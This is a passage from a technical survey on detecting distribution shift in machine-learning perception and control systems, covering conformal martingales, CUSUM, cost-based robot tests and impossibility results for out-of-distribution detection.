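p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration scores, two of them higher than s, p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03.

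If the new input is normal, its score and the 99 calibration scores are 100 draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 3% chance of being among the three highest. In general, a normal input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is useless. A useless detector would give abnormal inputs the same spread of p-values as normal ones.

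The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, an input that scored above all 99 calibration inputs would get a p-value of zero, although 99 examples can support a p-value no lower than 1 in 100. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 of them. The calibration inputs should not come from the training set, because networks tend to give lower anomaly scores to images they were trained on.

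### Exchangeability

The argument about ranks requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but consecutive video frames don't. Frame 501 looks much more like frame 500 than like frame 5, so the original order is more probable than a typical shuffled one.

As a result, unusual scores come in runs. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) describes a normal simulated drive in which the p-values dropped about five seconds in, as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct accurately. They recovered once the sign was out of view. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle their data before splitting off the calibration set, which makes that set representative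 of the whole recording, but the frames a car receives while driving cannot be shuffled in advance.

Engineers could keep only frames that are far enough apart for their scores to be weakly correlated. In the three driving systems that Cai and Koutsoukos studied, the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 at gaps of more than 9, 7 and 6 frames. At 20 frames a second, using every tenth frame would still leave two inputs a second. But weakly correlated scores are not necessarily exchangeable, because a car driving on a wet evening records only wet-evening frames, however far apart they are.

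A test can also treat a whole trip as one input. Trips are more plausibly exchangeable than the inputs within a trip, although trips on the same day still share the weather. The test then takes several trips to raise an alarm, so the alarm can prompt a repair or retraining but comes too late for the vehicle to brake in response.

### A bet against normality

A martingale test combines a sequence of p-values into a running value that can trigger an alarm at any time. This value is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the inputs are not normal. Before each input, the gambler chooses a payout function b(p) that is never negative and averages 1 if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The capital is then multiplied by b(p), where p is the new input's p-value.

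The function 0.5/√p qualifies because its integral from 0 to 1 is 1. It multiplies the capital by 5 when p = 0.01, leaves it unchanged when p = 0.25, and halves it when p = 1. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

On normal data the bets are fair, so the expected capital after the next input equals the current capital, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 100. Fair bets cannot raise the expected final capital above 1, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%.

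If the alarm is set to go off at 100, the chance of any false alarm over a whole deployment is therefore at most 1%. By comparison, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame gave 36 false alarms an hour in the earlier example.

The choice of bet determines which shifts the test can detect. The bet 0.5/√p works well when p-values become very small. With the dusty lens, they become only slightly smaller than normal, and the capital would typically shrink by about 9% a frame even though the shift is real. The gentler bet 0.9/p^0.1 multiplies the capital by only 1.43 when p = 0.01, but with the dusty lens the capital would grow by about 1.4% a frame and reach 100 after roughly 330 independent frames. Both bets belong to the family εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of ε to avoid picking one.

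Correlated frames undermine the false-alarm guarantee. If a hard-to-reconstruct sign gives six consecutive frames a p-value of 0.05, the test counts that one sign as six separate pieces of evidence. The bet 0.5/√p multiplies the capital by 2.24 each time, raising it from 1 to 125. Koutsoukos warns in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the martingale grows continuously on time-correlated inputs even when the data are normal.

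Another problem is that a long period of normal operation delays the detection of a later shift. With the bet 0.5/√p, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per normal input, so after 100 of them it is around four billionths. A shift would then have to produce 15 p-values of 0.01, instead of 3, to trigger an alarm.

### One calibration set for every test

Engineers usually compute every p-value from the same stored calibration set. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but the bets are no longer fair, even if the inputs are exchangeable.

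With 99 calibration scores, a new input gets p = 0.01 if it scores above all of them. Averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, this happens to 1% of normal inputs. For the set they did collect, the rate depends on its highest score. The rate is above 2% for about 13.5% of sets (0.98⁹⁹).

For a single test, the errors from lucky and unlucky calibration sets average out, but in a martingale the error from one set affects every bet and compounds, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Because no finite calibration set matches the population exactly, a betting strategy that adapts to whichever p-values have been too common would eventually raise an alarm on perfectly normal data. A fixed bet such as 0.5/√p can tolerate some error because it normally loses capital, but the 1% false-alarm limit is not proven.

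A larger calibration set reduces the error. With 9,999 calibration scores, the share of normal inputs with p ≤ 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with about 1 point for 99 scores. Engineers can also restore the guarantee by ranking each new score among all earlier ones, including those from deployment, and breaking ties at random. But a slow drift then becomes part of the reference and is harder to detect, because each dusty frame is compared with frames that were almost as dusty.

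### Several martingales to find the cause

Even when an alarm is correct, the operator still has to work out what to fix. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several martingales on different parts of a system and use the alarms to identify the cause. In their main example, an aircraft in the X-Plane simulator uses a camera to taxi. One martingale monitors features of the images and another monitors the outputs. A failing sensor makes the images grainy but should not change the distribution of positions and headings, and the remedy is to replace the sensor. A new airport with a runway of a different width changes both the images and that distribution, and the remedy is to collect more images and retrain the network, giving recent images extra weight.

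Hindy and colleagues do not use p-values. For each monitor, they train a small network to predict whether a sample is old or new. If nothing has changed, no network can be right more than half the time on average, so its predictions can serve as a fair bet. After n predictions, S of them correct, the capital is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

A correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The capital needs at least 13 correct predictions to reach the alarm level of 100, and it tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time.

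Hindy and colleagues' method detected sensor noise after 14.9 samples on average, close to that minimum of 13, and the new airport after 21.7. Vovk's 2020 conformal martingale method took 38.1 and 62.8 samples, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm in the 200-sample runs without a shift. Hindy and colleagues also tested a small robot that floats on a granite table to imitate weightlessness. Their method took 23.5 samples to detect noise, compared with 31.9 for Vovk's, and 18.2 to detect a changed starting position, compared with 58.3. The last result is a 3.2-fold speedup, the largest they report, although they claim their method is up to five times faster.

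The diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first, because most shifts eventually trigger more than one. Noise set off the sensor martingale after about 16 samples and the environment martingale after about 26. The right martingale alarmed first in every run with noise or a new airport. A third martingale, built for brightness, alarmed first in 89% of runs with a change in brightness. No theorem guarantees this order. Hindy and colleagues prove only that each martingale has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the chance that at least one of the three gives a false alarm is at most 3%.

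Repairs work much better when the diagnosis is correct. Sensor noise raised the mean squared error of the position and heading estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.175, while retraining on all the data with equal weight only reduced it to 0.549. At the new airport, the error was 0.771 with no intervention, 0.759 after replacing the sensor and 0.225 after weighted retraining. But these experiments only include causes that the designers had anticipated. An unforeseen fault could trigger one of the alarms, and the operator would then apply a remedy for a different fault.

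### CUSUM and the distribution after the change

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and avoids the problem of capital draining away during normal operation. It starts at W₀ = 0 and updates

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(g(x_t)/f(x_t))),

where f is the density of normal data and g is the density after the change. It raises an alarm when W_t exceeds a threshold b. The ratio g/f averages 1 on normal data, so it is also a fair bet. W_t is the logarithm of the capital, except that the gambler gets a refund whenever the capital falls below 1. Because of these refunds, Ville's inequality does not apply, and a false alarm will happen eventually. For independent inputs, the average time until it happens is at least e^b inputs.

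The dusty lens shows why the choice of g matters. If f and g are bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and δ, each score x adds δx − δ²/2 to the total. With the correct value, δ = 0.2, the total rises by an average of 0.02 a frame once dust is on the lens. At 20 frames a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to b = log 72,000, or about 11.2, and the alarm comes after about 560 frames, or 28 seconds. If the engineers had expected a larger change and set δ = 1, each score would add x − 0.5. With the dusty lens this averages −0.3, so the total keeps falling back to zero. CUSUM is very efficient when engineers know what the change will look like, but they don't know this for an unforeseen failure.

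Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, adapt a version that does not need g. They monitor networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. A car can measure the error of each prediction once the other vehicle has moved. Even in normal driving, these errors switch between a low and a high level. The switches are rare when cars follow one another on a highway but happen at most time steps in crowds of pedestrians, so an ordinary CUSUM could raise a false alarm at a busy junction.

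The detector combines each error with the previous one, which preserves information about how often the level switches. It then groups the pairs into blocks of 50 and measures how far each block is from a reference distribution of pairs from normal driving. The distance D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a function k that measures how similar two points are:

D² = average k within the block + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between the two.

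D is zero if the distributions match. The recursion becomes

W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ),

where ζ is a fixed offset. Nothing in it depends on the shape of the errors after the change. Guo and Su give a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm, which grows exponentially with the threshold, and an upper bound on the detection delay.

The delay bound requires ζ to be smaller than D, the distance that the shift produces, so engineers still have to assume something about the shift's size. The bound also includes a noise term of at least 0.20 for blocks of 50, and it becomes infinite as D − ζ falls to the level of that term. Guo and Su set ζ to 0.05, the average distance they measured on normal blocks. If ζ equals that average, the total's average step in normal driving is zero, although they say that the total drifts downwards.

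The experiments use recorded traffic from three datasets, with synthetic shifts that move vehicles' paths by about half a metre and raise the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89. The new detector's AUROC was 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the best competing method. At a 95% detection rate, its false-alarm rates were still 24%, 31% and 39%. When the distribution after the change was unknown, the new detector took 16.7 steps to raise an alarm. A CUSUM with the wrong model took 25.8 steps, but one designed for a minimum size of shift took 16.4, so knowing the approximate size of the shift helped about as much as the new distance measure.

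### Emergency braking in rain

The Vanderbilt detector combines conformal p-values, martingales and a running sum. Cai and Koutsoukos tested it on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a controller should stop the car 1 to 3 metres from the vehicle. The training images contain only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. On similar test images, the estimates are off by 0.56 metres on average. In one run with heavier rain, which affected the images but not the car's grip, the error grew to almost 9 metres and the car hit the vehicle.

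One version of the detector uses a variational autoencoder to produce many slightly different reconstructions of each frame. It computes a p-value for each reconstruction and combines them into one martingale value M_t per frame. It then accumulates these values over time with S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ), where δ is a constant. The other version uses a network that maps normal images close to a single point, and an image's distance from that point is its anomaly score. This version computes one p-value per frame and calculates the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames, so older frames don't affect its value.

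Ville's inequality does not guarantee a limit on false alarms for either version, because the p-values are not independent. Several reconstructions of one frame share whatever is odd about that frame, and neighbouring frames resemble each other. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this dependence, and they choose thresholds by searching for values that give few false alarms and short delays. Their formula also omits the 1 in the numerator of the p-value, so a frame that scores above every calibration image gets p = 0, which makes the martingale infinite unless the software sets a minimum p-value.

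In 200 simulated runs, the rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 and exceeded it in 92. With a window of 20 frames and the stricter of two thresholds, the distance-based version had no false alarms or misses. Its average delay was 13.3 frames, or about two-thirds of a second, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 18 metres. The autoencoder version took 17.6 to 19.8 frames, with at most two false alarms. When it weighted each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate, the delay rose to between 21 and 24 frames, although the paper's text says that all versions took fewer than 20. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that this slower response is appropriate because rain just above 20 barely affects the estimates.

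Zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 2.7% per run. Since the runs last about 7 seconds, that could mean about one false alarm every four minutes. The thresholds were also apparently tuned on the same runs. The distance-based version takes about 2.4 milliseconds per frame, but the autoencoder version with 20 reconstructions is too slow, taking 65 milliseconds per frame when frames arrive every 50.

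Cai and Koutsoukos also tested attacks on a different driving network, using black lines painted on the road. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. The alarms in the other 36 runs were also correct, because the input was unfamiliar even though it did not cause a crash.

### Testing costs instead of inputs

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) avoids alarms about harmless changes by monitoring how well the robot performs. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. New environments count as out-of-distribution only if their expected cost is higher than that of the training distribution.

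The method starts with a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. A robot's policy is the network that chooses its actions. Before training, engineers choose a distribution P₀ over policies. Training on m environments changes it to P, and the robot uses one policy drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

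expected cost ≤ average training cost + √R,

R = (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m).

D₂ measures how far training has moved P from P₀. The margin √R shrinks with more training environments and grows when the policy has to change a lot to fit them. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is at least 0.033.

If the average cost over n new environments exceeds the bound by τ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the p-value to exp(−2nτ²). Suppose the bound is 0.20 and the robot's average cost over 50 new environments is 0.40. Then τ = 0.20 and the p-value is at most exp(−4), or about 0.018. With the same average over 25 environments, the limit is exp(−2), or about 0.135, which is inconclusive. The robot would need 38 environments at that average to bring the limit below 0.05. Larger differences take far fewer trials. Three failures in three attempts, against a bound of 0.10, give a p-value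 of at most 0.008.

Farid and colleagues also run the test in the other direction, with a lower bound on the training cost, to show that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown".

Researchers trained a robot arm to pick up mugs in simulation, with a bound of 0.10 on its failure rate, and then tested a physical arm. The detector flagged bowls after three attempted grasps. When the researchers varied where they placed the mugs, it raised an alarm only at the widest range, 0.5 metres. They also tested a small drone that flies between cylindrical obstacles, making 10 flights in each new setting. The detector raised no alarm when there were fewer obstacles, but did when a fan produced the strongest wind, about 5 metres a second. The wind does not appear in the depth images that the policy receives, so a detector that relied on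 the policy's outputs could not have identified it. With narrower gaps between obstacles, the p-value was 0.19, which was too high to raise an alarm. If the drone's average performance had stayed the same, the detector would have needed nearly twice as many flights to raise one.

A simulation shows the advantage of measuring costs. With four randomly placed obstacles, the scenes looked different from those in training, but the drone's average cost was almost the same. A detector based on the softmax probability flagged 100% of the test sets, one based on the largest logit flagged 98.6%, and the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

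Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of trials fixed in advance. Farid and colleagues report the result after each grasp of a bowl, so the 5% limit does not apply to the repeated checks behind their figure of three grasps. They mention environments that arrive one at a time as future work. A betting test allows a check after every environment. If the bound on the failure rate is 0.20, the test can double its capital after each failure and multiply it by 0.75 after each success. At a failure rate of exactly 0.20, the average factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the capital stays level on average, and at lower rates it shrinks. If the training bound holds and the environments are independent, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value and raises a false alarm is at most 5%. At a true failure rate of 0.40, the alarm would typically come after about 29 environments.

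A cost-based test can raise an alarm only after the robot has performed worse. This delay is acceptable for an arm that drops mugs, but not for a car that hits people. The drone's cost partly avoids the problem because it increases as the drone nears an obstacle, so near misses count as evidence.

### What the guarantees leave open

Ville's inequality limits false alarms on normal data but does not guarantee that the test will detect a shift. Fog, for instance, removes detail and can make images easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. The anomaly scores would then fall and the p-values would move towards 1, where the bet 0.5/√p roughly halves the capital at each frame. Engineers who expect this can also bet on large p-values. But if a shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, the p-values look normal and no bet on them can be expected to increase the capital. Choosing a different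 score changes which shifts the test misses, but no test can detect every possible shift.

Any guarantees the papers give about detection come with conditions. Guo and Su's limit on detection delay applies only to large enough shifts. Farid and colleagues limit the chance of declaring harder environments safe, but their detector can satisfy that limit by returning "unknown", as it did for the drone in narrower gaps. The operator then still has to decide whether the robot should keep working.

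A limit on false alarms also doesn't prevent alarms about harmless shifts, such as autumn leaves when the calibration data come from summer. Calibration data from every season would avoid those alarms, but broader data also make real problems look less unusual.

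## Proofs about shifts that cannot be detected

A test on a stream of inputs can limit false alarms, but it detects a shift only if the shift changes the scores. The density of a good generative model can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, although it once seemed a safe choice of score because unfamiliar images were expected to be improbable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 images.

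They report the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, averaged 2.958 on new clothes and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest density.

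A Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, so the problem does not occur in both directions. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to variance. The pixels of the two datasets have roughly the same mean, but those of the house numbers vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their density further. Fog lowers contrast, so it could mislead a density monitor as it can an autoencoder.

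### High density in places where no data fall

One proposed cause is that in high dimensions the densest region can contain almost no samples. For 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the joint density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie at a distance of about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and the standard deviation of that distance is only 0.7.

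The difference is due to volume. At half that distance, 15.8, the density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher, but a ball of that radius has about 1/10³⁰¹ of the volume of a ball of the full radius. A sample near the origin is therefore extremely unlikely, even though the density is highest at the origin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images behave in the same way. The all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their Fashion-MNIST model, yet the model never generated one. Their typicality test raises an alarm if an input's density is unusually high or unusually low. The anomaly score is

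|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. For a batch of inputs, the test averages −log p(x) first. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from held-out normal data and compute the score of each.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, the score is ½·|1,000 − ‖x‖²|. On normal samples, ½·(1,000 − ‖x‖²) has a standard deviation of about 22, so the test easily rejects the origin, where the score is 500. But it accepts the point (31.6, 0, …, 0), where the score is almost zero. If the 1,000 numbers were sensor readings, one sensor would be 31.6 standard deviations from its mean and the other 999 would read exactly zero.

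*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same gap between dense and typical regions but proposes a different test. The test maps training images to sequences that look like random noise and flags a new image if its sequence does not.

### Poor estimates as a rival explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that typicality is the cause. That explanation would require house numbers to have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, but they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with unlimited samples. They think the models estimate the density badly in regions that matter little for generating images.

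A small error in a model's probabilities can make it rank every abnormal image above every normal one. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 abnormal ones that never occur in normal data. If the model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the abnormal images, spread evenly, each of them gets a probability of 1 in a million, while each normal image gets 0.99 in a million. The model's average −log p on normal images, the usual measure of quality, rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 abnormal images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect on the ranking.

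In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson show that flows learn the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most images, rather than what is particular to the training set.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that house numbers never occur in the true distribution is untestable. But one of their experiments supports the view that training is at fault. A density model trained normally on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.097 when detecting handwritten digits, far worse than guessing. When they also trained it to give digits a low density, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network could represent a density that separated the two sets, but ordinary training had not found it. However, this method is a form of outlier exposure,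 and it required knowing in advance that digits were the problem.

The typicality test can help a monitor under either explanation, so the dispute matters less for monitoring than it seems. If a model wrongly assigns unfamiliar images a very high density, a test that rejects very high densities will flag them.

### A shift that a given monitor never detects

Better density estimates would not remove the problem altogether. Whatever score a monitor uses, its threshold divides all possible inputs into a region A, where it raises no alarm, and the rest, where it does. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and α the false-alarm rate, so that P(A) = 1 − α. Now suppose the shifted inputs follow the normal distribution restricted to A. For any set of inputs B,

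Q(B) = P(A ∩ B) / (1 − α).

If α is above zero, Q differs from P, because inputs outside A have probability α under P and zero under Q. All inputs from Q are in A, so the monitor never raises an alarm on them and its detection rate is zero. Raising alarms at random on a share α of inputs would give a detection rate of α.

The proof also works for any smaller part of A, so it covers more harmful shifts than this one, which seems harmless because it only removes the strangest 5% or so of normal inputs. Suppose a perception model gets 1% of normal inputs wrong and the monitor raises an alarm on half of those. The other half, 0.5% of all normal inputs, lie in A. If the system moves to a place where it meets only inputs from that half, the model is wrong every time and the monitor never raises an alarm. The taxiing aircraft that mistook a side stripe for the centreline on a clear morning shows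 how this could happen. If an airport started every aircraft from that position, every run could fail on images that look ordinary.

A monitor that tests a stream of inputs can catch some of these shifts. If α is 5%, inputs from P restricted to A always produce p-values above 0.05. A gambler who bet on this would multiply their capital by 1/0.95 after each p-value above 0.05 and lose everything after any other. With exact p-values and independent inputs, a starting capital of 1 would pass 100 after 90 shifted inputs.

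### Different inputs with the same scores

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any score that a monitor computes from a single input, if different inputs can share a score, there is a shifted distribution Q with exactly the same distribution of scores as P. This holds even if the score is based on perfect knowledge of P. The detection rate on Q then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

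The proof constructs Q by moving probability between inputs that have the same score. Suppose two readings x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so changing the sign of x₂ leaves it unchanged. Flipping the sign of x₂ whenever the two readings have opposite signs makes their signs always match and raises their correlation from 0 to 0.64. A plot of the readings would show the change, but the density scores have the same distribution as before. Typicality scores depend only on the density, so their distribution is also unchanged, and a betting test on either kind of score would miss the shift.

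This construction would not work for a score that gave every possible input a different value, but the proof with the restricted distribution would still apply at any given threshold.

Improving a monitor for one shift can therefore make it worse for another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165 on handwritten digits and 1.000 on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes. A score that corrects for how well an ordinary image compressor compresses the image reached 0.932 on the digits but only 0.508 on the scenes. However, another score reached at least 0.961 on all eight test sets. The theorem guarantees that this score also misses some shifts, but these may not include any that researchers test or that a vehicle encounters.

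### Density depends on the choice of units

Le Lan and Dinh raised a different objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the objection is that an invertible transformation of a continuous variable can reorder its densities arbitrarily. The transformed variable carries the same information, so a ranking by density partly reflects how engineers chose to represent the data.

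One dimension is enough to see this. Let x be a sensor reading with density p(x), positive everywhere, and let F(x) be its cumulative distribution function, the probability of a reading no higher than x. Define a new variable u = F(x), which lies between 0 and 1. To get its density, divide the old density by the slope of the transformation:

density of u = p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

If x follows a standard normal distribution, a reading of 0 has density 0.399 and a reading of 4 has density 0.00013, so a density monitor would give the second a much higher anomaly score. Replacing each reading with its cumulative probability turns them into 0.5 and 0.99997, which both have density 1. A typicality test, which compares an input's negative log density with the average, also fails because both are zero for every input. A transformation with slope p(x)², where p(x) is the original density,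 would reverse the ranking. The new density would be 1/p(x), which is 2.5 at the ordinary reading and about 7,500 at the extreme one.

Nobody would choose that transformation on purpose, but engineers do choose between brightness and its logarithm, or between a distance and its inverse. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input normal operation can never produce has density zero in any units, so no transformation can give it a higher density than a normal input. This answers the objection for impossible inputs if the model has learned where the density is zero. It doesn't help with rare inputs, or with models such as normalizing flows that give every image a positive density.

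### When a detector can learn from normal data alone

The proofs so far start with a monitor and then construct a shift that defeats it. Learning theorists instead start with a class of possible shifts and ask whether any training procedure can handle all of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which such a procedure exists and conditions under which it does not.

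In their setting, an algorithm receives n training samples from the normal distribution and none from the shifted one. It then has to choose a detector from a fixed family, such as all neural networks of a given shape. In the simplest case, where it only has to tell normal inputs from shifted ones, a detector's risk is

R = (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · (1 − detection rate),

where π is the share of shifted inputs in use. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest in the family as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and shifted distributions in the class. Fang and colleagues also study a version based on AUROC, with broadly similar results.

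If the class contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable with any family of detectors that offers a real choice. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs can occur in both normal and shifted data. Suppose featureless grey frames make up 10% of normal frames and 40% of frames in fog. If 10% of all frames come from fog, then 9% of all frames are grey and normal and 4% are grey and foggy, so the best detector ignores grey frames. If half of all frames come from fog, then 5% are grey and normal and 20% are grey and foggy, so the best detector raises an alarm on grey frames. The training data do not show the share of fog or how often fog produces grey frames, so more of the same data cannot show which detector is better.

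Fang and colleagues prove that even if no input can occur in both distributions, detection is not learnable for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family can fit. The theorem assumes that some detector in the family accepts infinitely many inputs and that, for every input, some detector would flag it. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification because the training data contain examples of every class, but in shift detection the training data contain no information about where the shifted inputs will be.

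They also find that learning is possible with a large enough network if normal and shifted inputs do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but an image with 3,072 values of 256 levels each can take about 10^7,398 forms. The guarantee therefore has little bearing on any training set that engineers could collect.

Other conditions limit the distributions themselves. One requires that the family contains a perfect detector and that the combined density of normal and shifted data stays between fixed limits wherever either occurs. Normal inputs then can't be extremely rare in any region where they occur, so a large enough sample will cover them. Driving probably breaks this condition, since many rare scenes still count as normal.

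A more intuitive condition is a gap between normal and shifted inputs. If every shifted input is more than some distance τ from every normal one, and the space of inputs is bounded and closed, detection is learnable. Handwritten digits and photographs of animals may be separated in this way. Sets that resemble each other may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of overlapping sets as an open question. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

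### How much data is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic, partly because the definition of learnability is too strict. That definition, which they call uniform learnability, requires one sample size that is sufficient for every distribution in the class. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach any chosen accuracy, but the number of samples may depend on the distribution of normal data.

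When the gap has a known width τ, their algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each training sample, accepts inputs inside any ball and raises an alarm on all others. A shifted input is always more than τ from a normal one, so it can't fall inside a ball, and the detection rate is 100% however few training samples there are. The false-alarm rate falls as the balls cover more of the normal data. Developers can measure this rate on new normal data and keep collecting training samples until it is low enough, without any examples of a shift.

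Nobody can say beforehand how long that will take, because normal data could consist of any number of widely separated clusters. If engineers also know a limit on how widely the normal data spread, a fixed number of samples is enough. The table gives the results for several assumptions, each added to the assumption that normal and shifted inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the normal distribution | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
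|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap of known width | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a known limit on the spread of normal data |
| Normal or shifted data have a density that changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a known limit on the spread of normal data |
| Normal data fill a convex region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Normal data fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on the spread |

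A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the normal region is convex, an algorithm can safely accept everything between the training samples. This method fails if nearly all normal data lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because the polygon joining any finite set of those points misses almost all of the edge. Requiring the normal data to have a probability density rules this case out, because the edge then has probability zero.

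The first row gives their own negative result, which is stronger than the earlier one because it holds for any family of detectors and either definition. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below π(1 − π) for every pair of distributions. With π = 0.1, this limit is 0.09, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a risk of 0.10. Their proof uses an example in which a perfect detector would accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all shifted inputs fall on that number, an algorithm cannot identify it from samples of the others. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning is possible.

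The positive results make it less surprising that detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the abnormal images may be far from the normal ones. These results are harder to apply on the road, where rain can thicken gradually from a drizzle the system can handle to a downpour it can't, leaving no gap between normal and shifted inputs. They can also require an enormous amount of data. If normal data fill a 10-dimensional cube with sides 10τ long, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion balls, and the features of a typical network have hundreds of dimensions. Real data usually occupy a much thinner region, which would reduce the number, but engineers would have to know τ to benefit.

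### Who chooses the shifts

All the impossibility proofs depend on allowing any possible shift. They rule out a universal detector, but not a monitor that reliably recognises rain, darkness and a dirty lens. Zhang and colleagues therefore call on researchers to state which shifts a detector is meant to find, since comparing detectors makes little sense otherwise.

When engineers can describe a shift by a density q(x), the best score is the ratio q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of normal data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at any false-alarm rate. Changing units doesn't affect the ratio, because it scales both densities by the same factor. The density p(x) alone is not the best score in general, even if it is exact. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and used it to detect photographs of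 celebrities. The exact density had an AUROC of 0.96, while a partly trained copy of the model reached 0.98.

Several repairs for the likelihood problem are ratios of this kind, with q taken from a model trained on randomly altered images, an image compressor or a general model of images. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method, not just a fix. That seems right, but the ratio is optimal only for the chosen q.

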